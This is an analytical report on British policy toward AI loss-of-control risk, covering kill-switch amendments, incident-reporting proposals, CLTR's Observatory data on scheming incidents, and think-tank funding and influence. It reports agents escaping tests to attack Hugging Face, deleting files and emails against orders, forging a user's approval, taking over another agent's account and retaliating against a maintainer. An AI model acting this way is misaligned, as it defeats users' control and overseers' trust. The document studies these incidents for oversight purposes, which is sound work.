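A written question on 18 March raised the subject again, asking whether the bill's criteria would capture "novel failure modes" in AI systems. Narayan replied on 27 March that companies would have to report any incident that met the threshold "regardless of the cause", including one caused by AI, according to Parallel Parliament. This answered only part of the question, because a blackout caused by an AI system would be reportable but a new failure that staff caught in time might not reach the threshold. He also did not say whether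 anyone would have to identify AI as the cause or tell AISI.

### Proposals for a kill switch

In spring 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much stronger measure. His new clause would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency (text in Sobel, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Ministers would not have had these powers until they made the regulations.

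ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, backed the amendment and published the text. Eleven MPs supported it, including Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. The government would have had to give them as much notice of a shutdown as possible, and they could have challenged the decision in the High Court. After an incident, a data centre could have reopened only once it had reduced the risk and begun monitoring for new incidents.

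The government did not endorse the clause. The bill went to the Lords on 17 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It evidently had no shutdown power, since peers soon proposed one again. Howse (2026) reported in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* that parliamentarians complained in a debate on 14 July that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it".

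Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then proposed his own kill switch, for use if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. Ministers resisted it, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Published accounts of both amendments do not credit CLTR, and the proposals differ from its own. CLTR wanted power over the company that makes a model, whereas Sobel's clause targeted the building where it runs.

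Ministers did not object to emergency directions in general. In August they proposed an amendment giving themselves power to order essential services to stop buying from a supplier that threatened national security, according to ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. The cyber security minister, Liz Lloyd, said this would let them act "before a threat materializes". Supporters of emergency powers over AI could make the same argument, but her amendment was about hostile states and the companies connected to them.

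### The October announcement and the new clause

On 12 October 2026 the government said it was "examining stronger legal protections and preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems", in the words of the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), whose report closely follows the announcement. The government would extend two pilot schemes in which frontier AI had helped fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, and would consider changing the cyber security bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI. According to Tech.eu, it saw the new field of AI verification, which develops ways to check claims about AI systems, as an important part of the effort.

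The clearest change was in reporting. Officials would now examine how organisations could identify and report "near miss incidents", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. In February, Narayan had refused Mohamed's amendments, which covered near misses.

This was only a promise to look into the matter, as critics pointed out. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, whom she called the victims, and not to the companies that made the AI. If so, it would resemble PauseAI UK's amendment more than CLTR's 2025 proposal, which would have required AI companies to report.

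Within a week the government took a more concrete step, tabling an amendment on 19 October intended to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from happening again. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation (the detailed rules ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

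Critics thought the amendment went much further than this suggests. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that what appears to be the same clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The law could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Smith expected 26 October to be Parliament's only real opportunity to examine the clause.

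The two accounts are compatible, because a government can describe a clause's purpose while a critic describes everything it permits. If Smith is right about the clause's scope, ministers were seeking most of the first power CLTR proposed and part of the second. How far they could use either power would depend on regulations they had not yet written.

| Proposal | Date | What the government did | Months between |
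|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR: collect and investigate AI incidents | June 2024 | Promised to examine near-miss reporting (October 2026) | 28 |
| CLTR: powers to obtain information, direct AI companies and restrict access to models | September 2025 | Tabled a clause on AI incidents, with the details left to regulations (October 2026) | 13 |
| PauseAI UK and Mohamed: report new kinds of AI failure, including near misses | January 2026 | Refused the amendments (February 2026), then promised to examine near-miss reporting (October 2026) | 1, then 9 |
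| Sobel, and later Clement-Jones: a power to shut down AI in an emergency | Spring and September 2026 | Rejected a kill switch (autumn 2026) | Under 6 |

CLTR first proposed the general idea of incident reporting but waited longest for a response. PauseAI UK received an answer within weeks because it had written an amendment to a bill that MPs were already examining, and a minister has to respond to an amendment moved in committee but not to a policy paper. None of the official responses in the table cites CLTR, at least as published accounts report them.

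### Other explanations for the government's change

The incidents of summer 2026 best explain the timing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the models with internet access, and did not think the models had deliberately tried to escape.

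Official statements changed soon afterwards. By early August Narayan was willing to consider regulation that would force companies to test models before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*. That month the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, published interim advice on AI agents after several cases of unsanctioned activity, as Turner reported. The NCSC told organisations to keep the ability to "pull the plug" on an agent in an emergency, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. In his October speech, Narayan cited the Australian breach and said a breach of Britain's own defences seemed "likely, if not inevitable".

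Peers also cited the incidents. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on putting AISI's powers into law, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* traces the amendments to cases such as the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

However, the subject was already on the agenda before the incidents. MPs had debated the reporting and shutdown amendments before July. In April, AISI had found that Anthropic's Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, which led two departments to write an open letter to business leaders, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The change of prime minister in July might also have made the government more open to legislation, although Narayan remained responsible for AI and changed his own position.

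ControlAI's campaign was the most visible attempt to persuade Parliament. More than 100 parliamentarians supported the group by January 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. In September Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines this as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. Offenders could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The bill would also make it a crime to develop AI that does much of the work of AI research on its own.

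The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but it had no government support, and private members' bills seldom become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes such bills as a way to put pressure on the government. ControlAI probably did that by keeping the attention of MPs and peers on AI emergencies. But ministers accepted neither of its main proposals and moved towards incident reporting, a much smaller part of its campaign. They may have agreed to reporting more readily because the alternatives were a ban and a kill switch, though the official statements don't confirm this.

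AI companies added to the pressure. About 100 businesses, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in an open letter that attacks carried out by AI would spread within months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called in July for a global framework to test frontier models. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Such statements made it harder to dismiss the danger as campaigners' exaggeration. They gave less support to the case for British emergency powers, since Hassabis wanted the United States to lead his framework.

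The government had also commissioned RAND Europe to study how to prepare for a loss of control. In July 2025, two months before CLTR's report, RAND Europe recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting. In August the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed reporting duties for developers and powers for regulators to intervene. In October Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned publicly about autonomous systems that might evade human control. The Lords Library described all of these in its January briefing but did not list any recommendations from CLTR.

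CLTR may still have influenced officials in private, and its 2024 paper came before all of this advice. But others wrote the amendments that Parliament debated, and the summer incidents gave ministers a reason to act regardless of any report. The resemblance between the October measures and CLTR's proposals is therefore weaker evidence of its influence than it might seem.

### Arguments over emergency powers

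Supporters argue that an emergency is a bad time to write a law. CLTR drew this lesson from Covid-19, which showed the value of preparing for unlikely but severe events. If an AI company refused a minister's request during a crisis, the government would have to find a suitable existing power or ask Parliament for a new one while the damage continued.

PauseAI UK made the more practical argument that a legal order to switch off an AI system is useless if nobody has built a way to do so, and that the operator may resist if it has no substitute. A water company, for example, might prefer to keep a compromised system running if the alternative was cutting off the supply. The group therefore wanted the law to require a shutdown mechanism and a fallback before any emergency, and called the lack of such a requirement the most important weakness for the committee to examine.

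ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug" on a threat within its own territory. He has in mind criminals who use British data centres for cyber attacks and a company that secretly develops superintelligent AI there.

The government's reply that Britain cannot turn AI off is correct for most of the models British organisations use, since foreign companies develop them and can run them abroad. Closing a data centre in Slough would not stop an agent whose model runs in Virginia. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Lawyers writing for Mondaq thought a kill switch would work only if countries agreed when and how to use it.

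Shutting down a data centre could also cause an emergency. The cyber security bill classes data centre services as essential because so many other services rely on them, and closing a data centre to stop a single AI system might take a hospital's records offline too. Sobel's clause allowed a narrower order against the AI system alone, which would avoid some of this damage if engineers could separate that system from the others in the building.

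Smith mainly objects to broad powers over AI companies. The government introduced its October clause late, so Parliament had little time to consider it, and a minister could use wide discretion badly. Companies might also release their models later in Britain, which would leave British defenders without the best tools for finding weaknesses. She cites GovAI research which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union, compared with the United States. But Britain had no AI-specific law as of January 2026, according to the House of Lords Library, so the kind of rules she opposes may not explain much of the British figure.

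These objections are stronger against some of CLTR's three powers than others. The power to obtain information is the easiest to defend, because it shuts nothing down and is useful even when the model is abroad, provided the company wants to keep doing business in Britain. A power to direct companies depends on the same commercial pressure and could be too slow in an attack that lasts minutes. Restricting access to a model is more disruptive, but could stop a foreign system from operating in Britain when closing a British data centre could not. Its value would depend on whether hospitals, banks and water companies could manage without the model, which they would need to prepare for well before a minister signs the order.

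## Incident data gathered by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

CLTR had begun collecting incidents itself by the time ministers promised to look at near-miss reporting. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who had urged DSIT to gather such reports in 2024, was lead author of the first paper from CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory. The Observatory, whose prototype AISI funded, searches social media for cases in which AI systems act against their users' wishes. Its results are good evidence that such behaviour happens in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens or whether AI systems are becoming more prone to it.

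### What the Observatory counts

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the "covert pursuit of misaligned goals". A goal is misaligned if it differs from what an AI system's developers or users intend. Its pursuit is covert if the system hides its activities, aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. For example, an agent that deletes files its user wanted to keep may be misaligned. If it also hides the deletion to carry on with its own plan, it is scheming.

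The paper's totals cover "scheming-related" incidents, a wider category that requires only one of the two properties, so they include many cases of open disobedience with no deception. "Loss of control" is an even more dramatic label for some of these incidents, since a user who stops the program and restores the files from a backup regains control within minutes.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

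CLTR used open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available material. The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, where many software developers discuss their tools, for transcripts of people's exchanges with AI systems. They looked for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, such as "sandbagging" or "yikes", and had an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

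A cheap language model then discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant. The researchers instructed it to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts remained.

Next, a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored it from 0 to 9. The score mainly measures the strength of the evidence that the behaviour occurred. The model rated harm separately, so a well-documented minor incident can score higher than a serious one without a transcript. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour was a likelier explanation than an ordinary error. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt. In total, 895 posts scored 5 or more.

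Finally, the researchers removed duplicates. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that described the same product doing the same thing within 60 days. In one incident, which accounted for 112 posts, an agent built with the open-source tool OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring her orders to stop. After the researchers checked the larger groups by hand, 698 incidents remained.

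The manual check introduced some errors. The researchers split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents. By their own descriptions, two of the posts concerned the same deleted database, two concerned the same wiped codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. Such errors barely affect the total of 698, but they mean that the count of "unique" incidents is approximate.

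The scoring matters more, and to test it the researchers had two experts score 52 posts and compared their scores with those of nine models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This is a respectable result, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a rare error that matters in a very large sample. If Claude wrongly accepted one in 500 of the screened posts, about 365 of the 895 it accepted would be mistakes.

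### What the incidents were like

Most of the 698 incidents only just qualified. Claude gave 516 of them a 5 and another 152 a 6. The other 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this. In another case, a coding agent wrote itself a message approving a deployment, then claimed the user had sent it. In a third, an agent that had lost access to a chat service took over another agent's account.

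Users could usually repair the damage, but not always. A Google coding tool erased one user's entire drive, including years of photographs. The paper also reports a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after an internal coding tool deleted and rebuilt an environment. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and they acknowledge that the more harmful incidents they did find are hard to attribute to scheming, because a system that misunderstands an instruction can do the same damage as one that defies it.

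Other catalogues are much smaller, partly because they use different thresholds. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the American evaluation group METR, listed 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which also involved deception. The total of 44 is closer to CLTR's 30 high-scoring incidents than to its 698. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which covers AI harms of every kind and draws heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026.

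### The rise in monthly incidents

CLTR compared the first 32 days of its data with the last 32:

| Measure | 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 9 February – 12 March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

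The increase in incidents is far too large to be due to chance. The other two rows also make it unlikely that people were simply complaining more about AI. A constant rate of scoring errors would not explain the increase either, because errors would have risen only 1.7 times, in line with the number of screened posts.

None of this controls for how much people used agents, however. OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during the five months, so people were probably giving AI systems more work and more access to their files. Complaints about chatbots could have stayed fairly steady while the number of agents able to delete a database grew several times over. The paper lists wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to scheme as possible causes, but does not identify which was responsible.

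In August 2026 CLTR told newspapers that the Observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the June figure, and more than 1,600 so far that year, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). An anonymous online digest, Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, puts the July figure at 306, a rise of 93.67 per cent, which implies 158 in June. It also gives a total of 1,664 by August, without a starting date.

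July's 306 incidents work out at 9.9 a day, slightly below the average of 10.0 over the 32 days to 12 March. July may still have been a record for a calendar month, because the earlier peak was split between February and March. But if CLTR's method stayed the same, the count fell by about half between March and June and then returned to its former level, so comparing July only with June would wrongly suggest a steady climb.

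The researchers also reported that a growing share of incidents involved serious deception or conflict with users' intentions. This could matter more than the total, though the press reports do not quantify it. In a less serious August case, a man's OpenClaw agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for him, then apologised but could not put the stranger back, according to Arab48.

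### Why a doubled count need not mean a doubled rate

The number of incidents in the Observatory depends on how much people use agents, how often the agents misbehave, and how often users post the evidence. In this example, with invented figures, each of the three doubles in turn:

| | June | July, if use doubles | July, if posting doubles | July, if misbehaviour doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
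| Tasks in which the agent misbehaves | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Share of cases that users post on X | 16% | 16% | 32% | 16% |
| Incidents recorded | 160 | 320 | 320 | 320 |

The Observatory would record 320 incidents in all three versions of July, but the agents became less reliable in only one. If people used agents twice as much and were twice as likely to post about an incident, the count would quadruple to 640. A count of 320 would then mean that agents were misbehaving half as often for the same amount of use.

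Use and posting would each have had to grow about 2.2 times to account for the whole 4.9-fold rise. That is plausible over five months in which new agents became popular. Posting may also have increased in July 2026, when news of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face could have made users more alert to odd behaviour and keener to share it.

To measure the rate of incidents, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents carried out, ideally for each model and level of access. Even then, changes in how often people post about incidents could distort the rate. It would be better for AI companies to draw a random sample of their users' sessions each month and score them all by one standard. This would count both incidents and sessions, whether or not anyone had posted about them. Only the companies hold these records, so CLTR has good reason to ask for mandatory reporting, but a duty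 to report only serious incidents would still leave out the uneventful sessions.

The number of failures matters to government as well as the rate. If agents do twice as much work and remain equally reliable, people suffer twice as many failures, and emergency planners need to know that. Such a rise would not prove that the models had become more deceptive.

### Criticism of scheming research and the case for early warning

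Some of the best-known criticism of research on scheming came from AISI itself. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the institute compared the field with earlier attempts to teach apes language. As Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarise it, the critics objected that some experiments encouraged models to behave badly, that researchers collected anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses, and that showing a model can scheme does not show that it tends to.

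The Observatory deals well with the first objection, because its cases come from people who were trying to get ordinary work done. It deals less well with the second, because hundreds of screenshots collected by keyword are still anecdotes that people thought worth sharing. On the third, CLTR's data show that some models misbehave without researchers prompting them to, but CLTR accepts that it cannot calculate how strong the tendency is without knowing how often models behaved properly.

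They also acknowledge other weaknesses. Some screenshots may be fake, and a model's written reasoning, which some incidents rely on, may not reflect how it reached its answer. X attracts technology professionals, and most of this year's cases came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye. Many companies would not let staff publish a transcript. The wording is also open to dispute. The AI Security Institute calls it "cheating" when models break the rules of its tests, but adds that the word does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

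CLTR responds that an early warning does not have to be a precise measurement. It again points to near-miss reporting in aviation, and to Britain's medicines regulator, which collects patients' reports of side effects without confirming each one. Posts on X can reach an analyst within minutes, whereas the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident. CLTR suggests that a sudden spike in reports could prompt anything from a meeting with a developer to the use of emergency powers.

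The defence is convincing for the meeting, since a false alarm would only waste an afternoon. It is much less convincing for emergency powers, because ministers would need better evidence than a rise in posts to use them. The system would also miss any agent that hid its actions successfully, since users only post about deception they have noticed. A falling count could therefore mean that agents had improved or that they had become harder to catch. Several of the summer's serious incidents also began in tests that AI companies or AISI itself were running, where ordinary users could not see them.

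### Who has used the figures, and who paid for them

Other organisations soon repeated the August figures. The Royal Australian Air Force used them in a learning exercise in which readers also discuss social media posts as evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on them in its incident monitor, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), though AI generated the text and the OECD does not present it as an official view. Both repeat the same set of numbers, so they do not confirm the figures independently. It is unclear whether British ministers or select committees have relied on them.

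AISI's money came from its Challenge Fund, which opened to applications in March 2025, according to DSIT. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, so CLTR's grant was presumably in that range. The grant covered the prototype and the drafting of the paper. In August CLTR cited the government-funded results to the government when it repeated its call for mandatory incident reporting and emergency powers, which it had first made before collecting the data.

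Public funding does not make the evidence wrong, and without it the data might never have been collected. Applicants to the Challenge Fund propose their own projects within AISI's priorities, whereas GCHQ set the questions for the research it commissioned. CLTR also published its scoring instructions, its main search terms and references to many of the original posts, so sceptics can check much of the work.

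But both organisations have an interest in the result. A rising count supports CLTR's case for legislation and for the extra spending on monitoring that the paper recommends. It also helps AISI justify its work on loss of control. CLTR's connection with AISI can also make the charity's opinion look official. PhoneArena, a technology site, attributed CLTR's appeal to "UK regulators", although CLTR is a think tank and AISI has no regulatory powers.

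The funding also makes CLTR's influence on government harder to judge. If a minister cited the Observatory when introducing a reporting duty, CLTR could fairly say that its research had informed the law. But AISI funded that research because it already considered the subject important, so the citation would be poor evidence that CLTR had put loss of control on the government's agenda.

AISI could make the data more useful by paying a team with no policy proposals of its own to rescore a random sample of the posts, including those that Claude rejected. It could also ask the AI companies for the session counts that CLTR cannot obtain.

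## Claims of influence, funding and staff moves

CLTR's most prominent claim of influence over AI policy is that it helped persuade the Ministry of Defence to recognise extreme risks from AI in 2022. The ministry's strategy does recognise such risks, and CLTR says it commented on drafts, but the ministry's published credits name other people. RUSI and CETaS can show more easily that officials valued their work, because their clients said so in print. Staff moves complicate all such claims, since people take ideas from one job to the next without citing where they came from.

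### The claim about the Defence AI Strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) promised to take a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". A week later, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, a post on CLTR's website, that they had given feedback on parts of earlier drafts of the strategy and that several of its commitments "reflect our recommendations". They listed the commitment on existential risk, along with those on rigorous safety processes, international leadership on responsible use, and new methods of testing AI.

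All of these commitments are in the strategy, but some lack detail. The commitment on existential risk appears in the summary and again in a section on future security policy, where the ministry added that its risk management should allow for the uncertainty. That section gives no budget or deadline for the work. Most of the strategy is about adopting AI "at pace and scale". In his foreword, Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, complained that people too often spoke of AI as a potential threat, and the ministry wrote later in the document that AI "is not itself a threat".

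Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and recommends CLTR, says that the strategy "explicitly mentions AI as a potential extreme risk". This is accurate, but the ministry promised only to consider such risks while it bought and used more AI, which falls short of treating AI as an extreme risk.

CLTR's post is more cautious than its supporters' summary of it. The ministry intended to apply its existing safety rules to AI, and Whittlestone and colleagues objected that these would often be inadequate for modern systems. They asked the ministry to re-examine the rules, hire specialists in AI ethics and safety, and consider the "three lines" model of risk management that *Future Proof* had recommended for the whole of government. They also asked for an advisory panel on extreme risks from military AI and offered to support it.

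The strategy also went part of the way towards three of *Future Proof*'s proposals that are missing from the national risk documents:

- *Future Proof* wanted to keep AI out of nuclear command. The ministry promised to maintain "human political control" of nuclear weapons whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems, which leaves room for some use.
- *Future Proof* wanted a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a companion policy, rejected weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But it expected countries to struggle to agree on definitions and preferred to work on rules of use.
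- *Future Proof* wanted a new safety authority for defence software. The ministry gave the job of writing a framework for testing and certifying AI to existing bodies, including the Defence Safety Authority.

### Whom the ministry credited

According to the companion policy, the ministry's main partner on its ethical principles for AI was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and the two consulted more than 100 experts over more than 18 months. The policy lists the 15 members of an ethics advisory panel, including a BAE Systems engineer, a general and the head of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. The policy does not name CLTR, although CLTR staff could have been among the unnamed experts.

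The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit) has the kind of confirmation that CLTR lacks. The Centre described its partnership with the ministry in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), and the ministry described the same partnership in its own policy.

CLTR's absence from the credits is only weak evidence against its claim, because the credits are for the ethical principles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the panel had no part in its policy on AI safety or on lethal autonomous weapons, so its members are unlikely to have supplied the sentence on existential risk. In the strategy, the ministry also tells suppliers to keep up with research on "technical AI safety" and on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. These specialist terms suggest that someone who knew the research on AI risk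 contributed to the text.

That person need not have worked for CLTR. Five of the post's seven authors came from CSER, the Cambridge centre, one from GovAI, and only one, Jess Whittlestone, from CLTR. "Our recommendations" therefore came from three organisations, though Founders Pledge calls them CLTR's. CSER (2022) reports that it held its own workshops early that year on extreme risks and on future risks from military uses of AI. *Written Evidence*, a submission on defence procurement in Cambridge University's repository, had warned that AI in the systems the ministry was likely to buy would bring new vulnerabilities.

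In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government had already promised to take the long-term risk of non-aligned AI seriously. The defence strategy describes itself as a key part of that document, so officials could have taken the idea from the earlier strategy without outside help.

On this evidence, CLTR and its Cambridge colleagues probably influenced some of the wording, but it is much harder to show that they changed what the ministry did. In 2025, for example, the UK Ministry of Defence reported on the senior officers it had made responsible for AI ethics in each part of the organisation. These appointments resemble the clearer responsibilities requested in the post, but the ministry had promised such officers in the companion policy before the post appeared.

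### CLTR's other claims

Founders Pledge credits CLTR with "a proven track record" and says CLTR contributed to three policy changes: the defence strategy, the 2023 Biological Security Strategy and the longer horizon of the national risk assessment. It says the Biological Security Strategy relied on CLTR's "expertise and network".

Founders Pledge supports both the defence claim and the biosecurity claim with CLTR's own posts, according to a copy of the profile that preserves its links, so the profile doesn't independently confirm either claim. Founders Pledge also gives CLTR money, according to its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. Its opinion still has some value, because it presumably wants to know whether its donors' money achieves anything.

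The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Work* (2024) says that between March and May 2024 the centre wrote a brief for DSIT on how AI developers should manage risk and advised the department's policy teams on regulating frontier AI. It also joined a round table with Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, before a summit in Seoul.

The most interesting item on the list is a set of six commentaries on the Cabinet Office's draft assessments of chronic risks. The government published its Chronic Risks Analysis 14 months after the period the list covers, so CLTR had a chance to change the text before publication. That is better evidence of influence than a resemblance noticed afterwards. But officials had already written the drafts, so the commentaries cannot explain why the government began the assessments. Comparing the drafts with the final version would show whether officials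 took any of CLTR's advice.

Shortly before Labour won the 2024 election, CLTR briefed party representatives on a "three lines" structure for managing risk across government, according to the same list. The official risk documents published since then contain no such structure, so the attempt seems to have failed so far.

CLTR also publishes annual reports. Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report* reproduces CLTR's notice of the latest one to appear by the end of 2024. In the notice, CLTR thanks funders for their part in its achievements and calls Britain a world leader in AI safety, but does not say how much of that progress it caused.

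The table grades these claims alongside comparable ones. "Self-reported" means only the organisation or its supporters make the claim. "Confirmed by the recipient" means the official body has publicly acknowledged the work. "Independently shown" would require evidence from someone with no stake in the answer, such as a historian with access to the drafts.

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
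| CLTR commented on drafts of the Defence AI Strategy | Its post with CSER and GovAI | Self-reported |
| The strategy adopted CLTR's recommendations | The same post, which Founders Pledge cites; the commitments are in the text | Self-reported |
| The Biological Security Strategy included CLTR's recommendations | CLTR's post, which Founders Pledge cites | Self-reported |
| CLTR helped to lengthen the risk assessment's horizon | Founders Pledge's list | Self-reported |
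| CLTR commented on drafts about chronic risks | CLTR's list of its work | Self-reported |
| RUSI's 2020 study informed GCHQ's approach to AI | GCHQ's 2021 paper | Confirmed by the recipient |
| CETaS's 2024 study was useful to intelligence chiefs | Their joint foreword | Confirmed by the recipient, but as praise only |
| The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation helped to write the defence principles | The ministry's companion policy | Confirmed by the recipient |

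None of the claims is independently shown. The difference between the other two grades is also partly due to how each organisation works. An agency that has paid for a study has a reason to cite it, if only to justify the expense, while an official who gets free comments on a confidential draft has no such reason and may not be allowed to mention them. CLTR may therefore have had more influence than it can prove.

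The three organisations also set themselves different goals. RUSI's mission in 2020 was to "inform, influence and enhance public debate", according to Babuta and colleagues. Janjeva and colleagues write in their briefing that CETaS exists to "inform UK security policy". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) states a much more ambitious aim in *About*, to "transform global resilience to extreme risks". RUSI can meet its goal with a well-attended debate or a citation in Parliament. CLTR's donors expect new policies, so it has a stronger reason to look for its own ideas in government documents.

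### Where the money comes from

CLTR relies heavily on philanthropists. Its largest grant on public record is £4 million over three years, which Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended in August 2024 (*The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, 2024). The grant is for general support, so CLTR can spend it on whatever work it chooses. It comes to about £1.3 million a year, or roughly £120,000 for each of the 11 people on CLTR's staff page in May 2024.

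Open Philanthropy also offered to match whatever CLTR raised elsewhere, up to another £3 million. The offer encourages other donors to give, but it also makes CLTR more dependent on one funder. If CLTR raised £3 million elsewhere, Open Philanthropy would provide £7 million of the combined £10 million.

According to the EA Forum, CLTR's earlier donors included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term future; the EA Infrastructure Fund, part of the effective altruism movement; and the Powoki Foundation, which is concerned with dangers from AI and synthetic biology. The forum also lists a private foundation known mainly for social investment and for grants that help poorer countries, so some of CLTR's money has come from outside the group of donors concerned with extreme risks. AISI's grant for the Loss of Control Observatory added public money.

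Open Philanthropy made its grant under its advanced AI and biosecurity headings, which are also CLTR's two main subjects. It did not choose these subjects for CLTR, which had covered both in *Future Proof* three years earlier. A donor can still affect the debate by deciding which organisations grow. With £4 million, CLTR can hire people to study AI catastrophes, while a group worried about another danger may have to close.

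RUSI has a wider mix of income. Babuta and colleagues included its statement that support from members and revenue from research, publications and conferences had kept it politically independent for 189 years. The research revenue includes contracts such as GCHQ's, and RUSI also takes money from companies and foundations. Having many sources of income makes it easier for RUSI to manage without any one of them, but the client still sets the question for each contract.

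CETaS is closest to the state because the government commissions work from it and the Turing's defence and security programme supports it. Its 2023 briefing with CLTR carries a notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily the Turing's. The notice protects the authors' right to disagree in a particular paper, but it gives CETaS less protection from a minister who wants to change the direction of the whole institute, as Peter Kyle did in July 2025.

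A think tank that depends on government contracts may avoid offending the departments that commission its research. One that depends on donations can criticise the government freely, but it has a reason to tell donors that the danger from AI is serious and that its advice is working.

### People who moved between the organisations

The three people who wrote RUSI's 2020 study all later wrote for CETaS. They did not necessarily all change employers, since Marion Oswald has a post at Northumbria University and academics often write for several institutes. But CETaS gained people who already knew the agencies and had spent months interviewing their staff, which helps explain why its early work resembles RUSI's.

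Between 2019 and 2022, much the same small group discussed AI under the names of RUSI, GCHQ, the government's science advisers and CETaS. Alexander Babuta quoted Paul Killworth of GCHQ on the need for public debate about AI in a February 2019 article for RUSI, and Babuta and colleagues reused the quotation in their study 14 months later. The study also cites GCHQ's own article on AI from October 2019, which Killworth co-wrote. In 2022, by then a deputy chief scientific adviser, Killworth publicly welcomed the launch of CETaS.

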